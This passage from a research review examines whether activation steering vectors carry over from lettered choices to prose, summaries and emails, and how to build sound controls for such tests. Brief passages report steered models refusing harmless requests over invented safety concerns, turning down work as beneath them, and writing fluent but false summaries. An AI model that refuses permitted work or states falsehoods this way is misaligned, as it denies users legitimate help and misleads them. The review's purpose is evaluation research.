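Here w is the vector scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at that layer and c is the dose. At layer 23, moving the dose from the negative to the positive end of its range raised the probability of choosing the favoured task by 0.94. Steering only one of the two tasks changed it by 0.50. A constant bias towards answering "Task A" can't explain this, because it cancels out when the signs are reversed.

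An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, includes a random-direction control. On pairs where the model was undecided, a vector from layer 31 shifted choices by about 17 percentage points, while a random vector shifted them by −0.8 points on average. The move to an earlier layer probably explains much of the larger effect found later.

### Why the best layers differ

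Gilg and colleagues fitted and added a separate vector at each of 20 layers. Steering worked between layers 17 and 26 of 62, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35. Prediction of utilities for new tasks was best at layer 32 and nearly as good from layer 26 to 35.

A patching experiment suggests why the two peaks differ. Gilg and colleagues took activations at the closing token of one prompt and pasted them into a second prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order. This had almost no effect up to layer 24, flipped more than half of the answers between layers 28 and 34, and had almost no effect again from layer 35. The model seems to evaluate each task at the task's own words, then gather the result at the closing token and use it to answer. Layer 32 is therefore a good layer for reading the preference at the closing token, but a late one for editing activations at the task's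 words. Gilg and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The closing token also holds information about position. Pasting its activations from all layers into a second prompt flipped 84 per cent of answers when both prompts contained the same tasks, and 31 per cent when the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks. Renaming the options from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered the same-task rate only to 75 per cent. A vector extracted from this token during pairwise choices could therefore mix liking a task with a tendency to pick the second slot. The preference vector should largely avoid this problem, because the researchers extracted it from prompts with a single task.

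In Qwen 3.5 122B the same recipe predicted utilities slightly better than in Gemma (a correlation of 0.95 against 0.87) but never moved choices by more than 0.06 at the usual dose. The authors suggest that the cause may be Qwen's mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. But their pilot used just ten pairs and six layers, at 25, 50, 58, 69, 79 and 90 per cent of the network's depth. Steering works in Gemma from about 27 to 42 per cent, so the pilot tested no layers in that range. The authors tried larger doses only at 79 per cent, where steering also failed in Gemma.

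### Personas, ratings and prose

The vector came from the model's default persona, yet steering with it gave nearly full control over the choices of all six prompted personas, including a sadistic one whose preferences run against the default's. The vector therefore isn't tied to one set of preferences, but every persona still chose between two tasks, so this result doesn't show that the vector works in another response format.

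It also leaves open whether the vector acts on preference or on how prominent a task is in the prompt. Gilg and colleagues concede they can't fully exclude prominence. Asking the model which task it would rather avoid could help separate the two, because it should name the steered task less often if the vector raises preference and more often if it raises prominence.

The earlier write-up did test ratings, on 200 tasks in three response formats. Adding the vector at the task's words, as in the choice experiment, had no noticeable effect. Adding it at the start of the model's turn moved ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good", with a clear trend in two of the three formats. So the vector affected ratings only when it was added at a different position. This fits the patching result, since layer 31 would be late to intervene on the task's words but early enough for the tokens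 that follow them. However, the write-up describes no random control for ratings, and a vector that simply made the word "good" more likely would have produced the same trend.

The later paper gives examples, not averages, of how steering affects a 1-to-10 rating of willingness. The answers ranged from 0 to 12 out of 10, both outside the scale. In prose responses, subtracting the vector made Gemma refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns, while adding it made the model assert its own preferences and turn down work as beneath it. Turning down work is a strange result of adding a vector that is supposed to make tasks more attractive. Gilg and colleagues interpret the direction as a general evaluative stance, which is broader than liking a particular task.

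They also had a judge grade prose for evilness. With the sadistic persona active, steering raised the grade on questions about the model itself from 3.14 to 4.9. With the default persona, the grade stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale. The vector therefore doesn't add evil content by itself. However, the grade doesn't measure preference. These tests also used a vector fitted at layer 25 rather than 23, so they are not strict frozen-vector tests. The earlier write-up reported no strong effect on prose in a small sample.

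*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tested the other direction, from prose to choice. The researchers built a vector from short passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, such as contentment and dread. The model then wrote about two "zones" with meaningless names, and the researchers added the vector for only one of them. After steering had stopped, the model chose between the zones. Positive steering made it favour the steered zone. Part of this effect came through the text, because the steered descriptions still shifted the choice when the model reread them without steering.

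To measure the vector's effect apart from that of the steered text, Berg and Kaiser kept the text fixed and unsteered and added the vector only while the model processed the turns about one zone. The choice still shifted reliably in five of seven models, though not in Gemma 3 27B, the model that Gilg and colleagues steered. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, so the model may have stored something about the zone rather than about its own state. Steered text earlier in a conversation can also affect the choice, which is another reason to test each format in a fresh conversation.

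### Paper losses and realised losses

How much risk people take after a loss depends on whether they have realised it. An investor whose shares have fallen has a paper loss until they sell, and tends to take more risk in the hope of breaking even. Once they sell, the loss is realised and they take less risk. Economists call this the realization effect.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for it in language models. They wrote 756 matched pairs of prompts in which an outcome was either open or settled, and used the mean difference between the two versions' activations at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B as a vector. In 91 per cent of 756 new pairs, the settled version's activations lay further along this vector. The same was true in 81 per cent of 324 pairs that also asked for a bet or an investment choice.

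They then added the vector at the final token position while the model answered 648 prompts with two whole numbers, a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating from 1 to 5. A dose of +50 raised the average wager by 7.24 francs, and a dose of −50 raised it by 11.80. The effect at +50 therefore combines an increase of about 9.5 francs that occurs with either sign and a decrease of about 2.3 francs that reverses with the sign. The median change was zero at every dose, up to +150.

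Gemma's unsteered wagers may not depend on whether a loss is open or settled. If they don't, even a vector that perfectly converted one kind of loss into the other would not change the wager. Two results support this explanation. Across 25 unsteered models, settled losses raised wagers, whereas in people they lower them. And in Gemma, pairs that differed more along the vector didn't differ more in their wagers (a correlation of 0.07). Walsh and Barkett favour a version of this explanation, in which defaults and numeric anchors outweigh the status of the loss. They don't report the average difference between Gemma's unsteered wagers after open and settled outcomes, which would show how large an effect to expect from steering.

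Steering may also have failed to change the status that the model represented. A positive control should rule this out by showing that the vector affects something it ought to. Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each scenario as realised or paper, and the share of "realised" answers went from 14.0 per cent without steering to 19.8 per cent at +100 and 12.0 per cent at −100. These changes are in the right direction but small. The test also used a different vector from the main experiment, and some prompts contained the instruction twice. A more basic problem is that the unsteered model labelled only 52 per cent of scenarios correctly, barely better than guessing, so even a good vector might fail this test.

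The authors argue that a weak dose doesn't explain the result, because even a weak dose's effect should reverse when the vector's sign is flipped. A precise measurement would show that reversal, but they give no confidence intervals, and a general disturbance could hide a small reversal. Whole-number answers can also hide small effects. At −50, 222 of the 648 replies didn't contain exactly two numbers, though excluding such replies left the same pattern.

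Walsh and Barkett say their result is specific to one layer and one token position, and they propose trying layers 14 to 22 and all positions. The preference experiments suggest that the choice of layer could matter a good deal, since the same method gave nearly full control at one layer and almost none at another. Walsh and Barkett's vector also came from descriptions of a situation, while the own-choice vectors in the gambling study came from the model's decisions. Its failure is little evidence about whether a vector for willingness to bet would work.

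### When the model may decline to choose

A steering test that compares a model's stated values with its choices needs a rule for whether neutral answers count. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared 24 models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. They measured stated preferences by asking the models which of two values should take priority. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas and counted each choice as a win for the values behind the chosen action.

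When the models had to pick a side in both formats, agreement between the rankings varied widely. Letting them answer "equal" or "it depends" to the stated questions raised agreement substantially. In Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below in many models. The rankings exclude neutral answers, and some models gave so many that few other answers were left to rank.

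A vector could therefore seem to carry over or not depending on the answers on offer. Suppose that a model compares honesty with privacy 100 times, and that under forced choice its neutral answers would split evenly:

| | Honesty | Privacy | Depends | Honesty's share, neutral answers left out | Honesty's share, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 6 | 4 | 90 | 60% | 51% |
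| After steering | 12 | 3 | 85 | 80% | 54.5% |

The same change is 20 points by one measure and 3.5 by the other. If the researcher used the first measure for stated preferences and the second for dilemmas, the vector would seem to act mainly on stated preferences. Offering the same answer options in both formats and reporting the share of neutral answers would avoid this error.

It also affects how to read the preference vector's results, because Gilg and colleagues made the model choose. On pairs where the model had no real preference, steering may only have broken a tie, but it also overrode strong preferences, such as the sadistic persona's preference for harmful tasks, so tie-breaking can't be the whole explanation.

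### Reading a direction and moving along it

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why a direction can be easy to read but useless for steering. Let r be 1 for tokens that express a concept and 0 for all others. For a small push along v, the change in those tokens' total probability is roughly

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where J is the Jacobian from activations to logits, and the standard deviations and the correlation are weighted by the model's current probabilities. The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the push affects the output at all. The second, responsiveness, is how open the output is to the concept in this context. The third, alignment, is whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

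Responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability the model already gives the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and about 0.1 when q is 0.01, so with the other factors equal, the same push moves an evenly balanced choice five times as far as an unlikely answer. The early preference experiments used pairs on which the model chose each task at least 20 per cent of the time. Responsiveness is much lower when the model puts nearly all its probability on one round number for a bet.

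Detecting a concept depends on what earlier layers have written into the activations, while steering depends on what later layers do with them. None of the three factors measures how well v separates one kind of prompt from another. Over 50 concepts and four models, Shafran and Geva found that low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84 per cent, low responsiveness cut it by 95 per cent, and low alignment could reverse it. When they restricted classifier vectors to directions with high capacity, median steering performance improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while accuracy in detecting the concept fell by only 3 per cent.

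*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also links success to how a vector projects onto the output tokens, but a vector that promotes an answer letter meets that standard too.

Successful steering also does not show that the model ordinarily relies on the direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a steering vector as a control handle, and requires separate evidence for the claim that the model uses the corresponding variable. Gilg and colleagues looked for such evidence by deleting the preference direction from every token's activations. Between 98 and 99 per cent of Gemma's choices stayed the same, whereas deleting random directions left only 75 to 96 per cent unchanged. They suggest that the model spreads the computation over many directions, so it can still choose without this one. Deleting several preference-related directions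 at once would test this explanation.

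## From one writing task to another: summaries and emails

A steering vector can lose its effect even when the model writes prose both in the examples used to build it and in the test. Option letters and rating scales can't explain such a failure. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built vectors from short answers and found that many worked less well in summaries and emails.

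### Thirty-six writing preferences

The preferences come from PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes for imaginary users who want, for example, rhyming lines, emojis or a sharply critical tone. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) introduced the benchmark. According to the paper, each user's preferences shouldn't overlap or contradict one another, and models shouldn't follow them by default.

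Subbiah and colleagues used the persona-vector method that Bas and Novak also adapted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the instructions and the everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, and GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly each answer showed the preference, from 0 to 100. To get the vector, the researchers averaged activations over all the tokens in each answer, then took the difference between the mean for answers that showed the preference and the mean for answers that didn't.

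For each vector, the researchers then searched for the layer (16 or 20) and dose that gave the highest preference score while keeping average coherence, also graded from 0 to 100, at 75 or above.

On the short questions, six preferences ranked among the ten strongest in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Six others ranked among the ten weakest in both: tweet style, third-person narration, question-and-answer structure, rhyme, conditional expressions and screenplay style. Emojis worked very well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama. Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often failed to show the preference.

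Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for preferences that shape the whole text and resemble what models usually write. This explanation fits rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines, while the vector is an average over every token. It fits less well for rhetorical questions and capitalised words, which are also local, and for a screenplay's layout, which shapes the whole text.

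Resemblance to ordinary output is a more plausible explanation, but it may have inflated the ranking. Like Bas and Novak's trait scores, these scores have no unsteered baseline, and chat models often answer practical questions in formal bullet points without steering. The result for informal tone is more convincing, because a model can't be both formal and informal by default.

### From short answers to summaries and emails

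The researchers then took the vectors they had tuned on short answers and applied them unchanged while the models did longer tasks. The models summarised news stories, forum posts, encyclopedia entries, paper abstracts and film reviews, or wrote emails based on other documents. The researchers did not test whether a vector tuned on summaries also works on emails, or the reverse.

The scores changed considerably, in both directions. Second-person narration and header structure carried over poorly in both models, while tweet style, one of the weakest preferences on the short questions, scored much higher. More summary preferences than email preferences weakened. The authors suggest that a distinctive style is less natural in a summary, but PLUME assigns different preferences to the two tasks, so the preferences themselves may explain the difference.

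A different judge, GPT-4o, graded the summaries and emails from −2 to 2, and the paper doesn't explain how it converted these grades to the earlier 100-point scale. If the conversion was linear, a neutral grade of 0 would become 50. The first judge might have given the same text 10 for showing little sign of the preference, in which case the score would rise by 40 points without any change in the writing. Giving both judges the same texts would show how much of the difference comes from grading.

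A score can also fall from one task to the other even if the vector works equally well in both. Even without steering, an answer to a question about improving one's public speaking is more likely to have headings than a summary of a forum post. Suppose steering raises the header score from 60 to 80 on questions and from 10 to 30 on summaries. The steered scores differ by 50 points, but the vector adds 20 in each case. The paper reports no unsteered scores that could rule this out.

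The tuning may also have widened the gap. The researchers compared up to ten combinations of layer and dose on only five questions each, then fine-tuned the best one. The best score in such a search is usually partly luck, so the chosen combination would tend to score lower on new prompts of any kind.

### Several preferences at once

Subbiah and colleagues also tried combining vectors. Used singly, the vectors had average preference scores of about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama. With two at once, on the short questions, the averages were:

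| Method | Qwen: preference | Qwen: coherence | Llama: preference | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap removed, then added | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Added at different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Mean of the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Mean of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Mean of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

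Every method lowered the preference score by at least 15 points, and only the equal-length methods kept average coherence above 75. But those methods also weaken each vector. They scale n vectors to length 1 and add

α × (1/n) × Σ v/‖v‖

so each preference gets a push of length α/n. The researchers set α to twice the average length of the original vectors. With two preferences, each therefore gets a dose of about 1, and with four, about 0.5. When they tuned the vectors singly, they had searched doses from 1 to 5. Weaker expression is what one would expect from these doses even if the vectors didn't interfere with one another.

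The same arithmetic explains why coherence rose as the researchers added more preferences with this method. If the vectors are roughly at right angles, the combined push has length α/√n, which shrinks from 0.71α for two vectors to 0.50α for four. The top two methods in the table avoid this shrinkage, but their combined push damaged the text. On the summaries and emails, most methods left the average grade at or below zero once four vectors were active, so on balance the grades showed no sign of the preferences. Conflicts between preferences probably don't explain the low grades, since PLUME's designers tried to avoid contradictory ones.

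### Four properties of a summary

In 2024, Joschka Braun and others pointed out in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that researchers mostly test steering on artificial tasks such as multiple choice. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested steering on summaries of chat dialogues (the SAMSum dataset), news articles (NEWTS) and scientific papers (arXiv). They used 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

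| Property | Text behind the vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Positive and negative sentences on the same subject | A word list and a classifier, from −1 to 1 |
| Toxicity | Hostile and neutral passages with the same information | Two classifiers, from 0 to 1 |
| Readability | Simple and sophisticated summaries of an invented article | Two models, one of which estimates a US school grade |
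| Topic | One topic's description against those of 49 others | How much of the topic's typical vocabulary appears |

Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the pairs for the first three properties, and the researchers used 100 pairs for each. Each vector is the mean difference in activations at the last token.

Topic, sentiment and readability moved in the intended direction across all three datasets and all model sizes. In Llama 3.2 1B, a dose of 2 raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.79. The vectors generally didn't change the other properties, which is good evidence that they are specific. The exception was the toxicity vector, which also made sentiment more negative. The results show that the vectors can control summaries, but the researchers didn't measure their effects on isolated sentences, so we can't tell how much of the effect was lost between sentences and summaries.

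The topic result is the easiest to explain without assuming that the summary's subject changed. All 49 pairs for a topic share the same positive text, so averaging doesn't remove that text's peculiarities. The description also contains much of the vocabulary that the score counts, so a vector that only made those words more likely would score well.

### The price of a larger dose

To check their automatic scores, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade 250 summaries at each dose from 0 to 1 for simplicity, fluency and faithfulness to the source. The vector was evidently the one for readability:

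| Dose | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

A dose of 0.5 gave the whole gain in simplicity. Tripling it added nothing and cost 0.30 in fluency.

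The researchers report substantial damage across the models at doses beyond 2 in either direction, though the toxicity vector was harmful above 1. At the largest doses, the text became repetitive. Llama 3.2 1B wrote a single swear word over and over at a toxicity dose of 5, and mostly repeated "and" at −5.

False statements appeared earlier. People counted contradictions of the source in news summaries from Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B at doses of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, with 25 summaries per setting. Across both models and both signs of steering, there were 26 contradictions per 100 summaries with the sentiment vector and 15 with the readability vector, compared with 10 without steering. The samples are small, but the larger increase for sentiment makes sense, because it is harder to make bad news cheerful than to simplify it without changing the facts. For example, one article was about Finnair,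 which had been criticized on social media for flying over Ukraine. With positive steering, the smaller model wrote that people had praised the airline for reassuring passengers.

### When damage looks like control

Judges can misgrade broken text, but damage can distort an average even if every grade is reasonable. If a share d of the outputs collapses, the average score is

S = (1 − d) × S(intact) + d × S(collapsed)

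Suppose 30 per cent of the summaries collapse into swearing that a classifier scores at 0.9 for toxicity, while the rest stay intact and score 0. The average is 0.27, although no readable summary has become more toxic. At a toxicity dose of 2, Llama 3.2 1B's summaries also averaged 0.27 on one classifier, but 0.04 on the other. The real mixture may have been different, but the average alone can't show whether some summaries collapsed or all of them became moderately more toxic.

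The readability grades show the same problem in both directions. At −5, simplicity fell to 0.02, but fluency was only 0.24, so much of the text must have been close to gibberish, and the low simplicity score is weak evidence of steering towards complex prose. At +5, which should make the text simpler, simplicity also fell below its unsteered level. Splitting the change as before gives a directional part of about 0.26 and a common part of about −0.53, so at this dose the common damage was about twice as large as the directional effect.

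Scoring the trait and the quality of the text separately exposes such cases. A researcher can then compare vectors at the same loss of quality, or set a minimum quality before choosing the dose, as Subbiah and colleagues did. Their minimum applied to the average, however, so an answer with low coherence could still count towards the trait score. For example, four answers with a coherence of 90 and one with 15 average 75. Scoring the trait only in answers that individually meet the minimum would exclude the fifth, but the researcher should also report how many answers failed.

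Coherence alone is not enough to judge a summary. The sentence about Finnair is fluent but false, and checking it requires the source article. Successful steering can also lower automatic quality scores. Simple prose repeats more words because it uses a smaller vocabulary, and a cheerful summary may overlap less with a neutral reference summary even if it is entirely true.

### Steering and prompting together

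Braun and colleagues also added a request to the prompt, such as to emphasise positive outcomes. They conclude that steering controls the output more strongly than prompting in small models and about equally in large ones, but that prompting hardly affects text quality.

Steering's advantage over prompting in small models depends on the dose. In Llama 3.2 1B, asking for positive sentiment raised the sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27, slightly more than the 0.20 that steering achieved at a dose of 1. Steering was clearly ahead only at a dose of 2. For readability, asking for simple language and steering at a dose of 1 each lowered the estimated school grade from 12.6 to just over 10. Asking for complex language raised it to 15.2, more than steering did at doses of −1 or −2.

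Combining steering with a matching request allowed smaller doses. In Gemma 3 12B, a dose of 0.5 with the request moved sentiment about as far as a dose of 1.5 without it. Part of that shift came from the request itself, because the researchers switched from a neutral prompt to an encouraging or discouraging one as soon as the dose differed from zero. The smaller dose is still useful in practice because it is well below the range where fluency and accuracy suffered. At larger doses, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone did.

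Another way to limit the damage is to stop steering when the activation is far enough along the vector. At each token, the researchers measured the activation's position on the line from the average negative example (0) to the average positive one (1), and added the vector only if it was at most 1. This protected the text but weakened control, so it reduced the trade-off but didn't remove it.

In Llama 3.2 3B, toxicity rose strongly at moderate doses only when the researchers combined the vector with a request for toxic language. The model could therefore write toxic summaries without breaking down completely, but the vector alone didn't make it do so. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training and say that the vector does capture the direction of toxicity. But a vector that just makes swear words more likely would probably also produce endless swearing at a high dose.

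### Surface properties and dispositions

Sentiment should plausibly carry over more easily than a disposition such as sycophancy. Almost every sentence offers a choice between warmer and colder words, so a small push at each token can add up in any kind of text, whereas sycophancy needs a user to flatter and refusal needs a request to turn down. Sentiment scores also depend heavily on individual words, so a vector that makes positive words more likely will raise the score in a dialogue summary as well as in a news summary.

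The results support this only in part. Sentiment vectors from single sentences worked in summaries of three very different kinds of text, and the emotion vectors in the image experiments transferred between text and images. But most of the PLUME preferences are also matters of style, and header structure carried over poorly, while rhyme barely worked in the first place. Toxicity is also visible in the wording, yet its vector had little effect until the text degraded. Sycophancy, by contrast, rose in free text in all three experiments that tested it with vectors from lettered questions. Neither summary study steered both a disposition and a surface property under the same conditions, so they can't show which carries over better.

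More of the results fit a narrower explanation, that a property carries over if the new task offers many chances to express it and training hasn't taught the model to avoid it. Sentiment and readability meet both conditions, headings in a short summary fail the first, and toxicity fails the second. This doesn't explain why steering emoji use worked well in Qwen but not in Llama, even though emojis fit into almost any text.

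## How to test whether a steering effect carries over

A steering vector may change lettered answers but not free text for several reasons. The vector may consist mostly of format features. The model may represent the trait separately in each format, or use one representation that has little influence on what it writes. The free-text score may also miss a real change. The steps below help to distinguish these explanations, and some guard against the opposite error, in which a shared cue or damaged text makes a vector seem to work in both formats.

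| Step | What a clear result rules out |
|---|---|
| Fix the vector, layer, token positions and dose before scoring the second format | Retuning as the reason for a success |
| Apply the vector in both formats | A vector that never worked at all |
| Apply random directions in both formats | General disturbance as the reason for a success |
| Move the second score with a vector or prompt made for that format | A score that misses real changes |
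| Apply the second format's own vector in the first format | Fully separate representations, if it works there |
| Raise the dose in the second format | A weak but usable influence on the output, if nothing happens |
| Score an unrelated trait in both formats | Format features, if the unrelated trait stays put |
| Remove or reverse shared cues | A cue as the reason for a success |
| Grade the quality of the text separately | Damage as the reason for a success or a failure |

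The first three steps can't explain a failure by themselves, but without them a success is hard to interpret.

### Fixing the intervention

The researcher chooses the vector, layer, positions and dose using only the first format, then keeps them for the second. Raj followed this rule strictly and never changed a fixed setting because of a poor result on new data. If a researcher tries ten doses in the second format and reports the best one, part of the reported effect will be luck.

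If the test compares the vector with a second one, the two also need similar lengths, because otherwise the longer vector would seem to steer better at the same multiplier. Tan and colleagues therefore rescaled vectors from different versions of a dataset to the length of a baseline vector.

The second format should resemble the setting in which people will use the vector. Pres, Ruis and colleagues made this argument early on, in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024). They added Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector to Llama 2 7B at twice its usual strength and asked the model to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when given lettered options. Without the options, it answered that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization". One prompt is weak evidence against the vector, which had raised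 the average free-text grade in the original experiment, but it shows how success with lettered options can mislead about free-text behaviour.

Pres and colleagues also asked for a measure that takes account of the model's probabilities, scores that can be compared across behaviours, and a comparison with the unsteered model, which several later studies omitted.

### Random directions and equal disturbance

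The usual control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. But vectors of equal length don't necessarily disturb the model equally, since it may be sensitive to some directions and barely affected by others. If the random vectors mostly point in directions that barely affect the model, almost any steering vector will have a larger effect than they do.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, matched their controls on how much each vector changed the model's predictions on neutral prompts. They measured this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

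κ = average over neutral prompts of KL(unsteered predictions ‖ steered predictions)

For each vector, they searched for the dose that brought κ to between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens, without looking at the behaviour they wanted to change. A short derivation shows what this achieves. For a small dose c,

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information, describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Solving for c and multiplying by the score's slope along v gives

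effect ≈ √(2κ) × (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

When κ is fixed, vectors differ only in how much of their disturbance changes the score s. A transfer test could use the same budget for both formats, because the neutral prompts belong to neither.

Luo and colleagues tested an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3 14B on forced choices. It raised the score by 4.23, more than any of 320 random directions did. The random directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the real effect. A random direction and its reverse are equally likely, so directional effects should cancel in this average, leaving the common part, the change that any disturbance of that size tends to cause. The reversed vector lowered the score by 3.90, so the real vector's effect had a directional part of 4.07 and a common part of only 0.17.

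The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If the researcher simply ranks the steering vector among B random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). That is 0.003 for 320 directions but 0.11 for the eight that Kocielnik and colleagues used in each model of the risk study. They could set a stricter threshold only by assuming that random effects roughly follow a normal distribution.

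A shuffled control seems more demanding, but a shuffled vector can still be close to the real one. The researcher randomly swaps the positive and negative halves of the pairs and rebuilds the vector, which should remove the trait and keep everything else. When Luo and colleagues did this 320 times, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, so the real vector failed the comparison, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it.

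Shuffling can fail in this way because pair differences often lie along much the same line. Swapping the halves of a pair reverses its difference but leaves it on that line. The reversed and unreversed differences mostly cancel, but the small remainder still points along the line, in one direction or the other, and rescaling restores it to full strength. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosines is approximately

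A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of the real vector and rms is the root mean square. In their main case A was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem. Yuan and Vlachos's shuffled control may have failed in the same way. Anyone who uses shuffled controls should report their cosines with the real vector.

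Outperforming random directions is also a weak test of a steering vector. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, control vectors with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73 per cent of its effect on average. The real vector did better than directions nearly perpendicular to it, but many other directions would also have worked well.

### Whether the second score can move

If a steering vector doesn't change the trait score in the second format, that result is informative only when something else can change the score. The simplest positive control is to prompt the model to show the trait. A vector built in the second format is a closer comparison because it also acts directly on the activations.

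Luo and colleagues went further and measured how large an effect their test could detect. They made artificial vectors with a known cosine t to the gradient g of the behaviour score:

v(t) = t g + √(1 − t²) n

Here g and n are perpendicular unit vectors. At t = 0.20 the vectors raised the score by 4.27 and passed an initial screening rule, but at t = 0.15 they raised it by 3.94 and failed. The real vector had a cosine of 0.154 with the gradient, so the rule might have rejected an effect of the size the researchers were looking for. The rule was strict partly because the vectors also had to beat shuffled controls that resembled the real vector.

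A steering effect can appear in a model's word probabilities even when the sampled text doesn't show it. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B towards preferring immediate rewards and gave it a sentence to complete about having a new car now or a better one in a year. Before steering, "immediate" wasn't among the ten most likely words. Steering raised its probability to 0.39, equal to that of "latter". The model chose the "latter option", but another sample could easily have gone the other way.

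Once a second vector works in free text, it can also be tested on the lettered questions. If it moves both scores, the two formats share at least one effective direction, and the original vector probably failed because the recipe picked up format features instead. If it moves only the free-text score, separate representations become more likely, though the vector could also consist of features specific to prose. The own-choice and description vectors in the risk study come close to this pattern, since each kind mainly moved its own measure.

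A larger dose can reveal a shared representation that only weakly influences the second score. If the weight on the trait is 1 for the first score and 0.05 for the second, a dose that shifts the first by 10 shifts the second by only 0.5, which could be lost in the noise. Doubling the dose should double both effects as long as the approximation holds. The researcher needs to repeat the random controls at every dose. In the risk study, raising the dose from 1 to 8 made random directions disturb the questionnaires five to nine times as much, so comparing a large dose with small-dose controls would have produced false successes.

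### Other traits, shared cues and damaged text

An unrelated trait shows whether the vector pushes on the format. If a caution vector raises ratings of warmth as much as ratings of caution, it probably favours high ratings. Raj ran a version of this test within lettered questions by steering one behaviour and scoring another:

T(i → j) = score on behaviour j when steering behaviour i − unsteered score on j

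He found that the cosine between two vectors predicted this effect only modestly, so measuring angles can't replace running the test. The choice of traits also matters. Corrigibility and survival instinct, for example, may be linked for reasons other than format, so an effect on both wouldn't show that the format was responsible.

Sometimes it is better to test the same trait in a situation where it should produce the opposite answer. Luo and colleagues presented 64 facts twice, once with a user who got the fact wrong and once with a user who got it right. A vector that reduces sycophancy should make the model correct the first user without contradicting the second. They tested Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each with two ways of scoring fixed answers. In all four combinations, the vectors raised the score for correcting the user who was wrong. In three, they also made the model less inclined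 to agree with the user who was right, which looks more like contrariness than honesty.

The one clean result, Qwen's score for choosing between complete answers, didn't carry over to free text. Three people rated what the steered models wrote about the same facts:

| Model | Fixed answers | Free text: change in correct facts, user wrong | Free text: change in correct facts, user right |
|---|---|---|---|
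| Qwen3 14B | Passed on one of two scores | +1.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Failed on both scores | +17.2 points | +3.1 points |

Because the vectors were frozen, a researcher choosing a model by its forced-choice results would have picked the one in which steering did little for free text. Qwen's forced-choice pass was also weak. Its preference for the right answer grew when the user was wrong, but the share of questions it got right fell slightly, from 79.7 to 78.1 per cent. The free-text result covers only short answers, since nearly all of them reached the 64-token limit.

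An automatic judge could not have replaced the human raters here. The three raters agreed on the factual stance of every answer. The judge, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.56 overall against their labels on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. Luo and colleagues required 0.80, so they treated its grades as exploratory.

A vector can also appear to carry over because both formats share a cue, such as larger numbers for riskier choices. Kocielnik and colleagues removed such cues by deleting shortcut directions from their vectors, which risks deleting part of the trait too. Reversing the cue in the task avoids that risk. For example, the model in the card game could choose how many cards to leave face down. A vector for risk-taking should then lower the number, while a vector that favours large numbers should raise it. Relabelling lettered options and testing cross-rule transfer also make the trait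 and the answer label predict different results.

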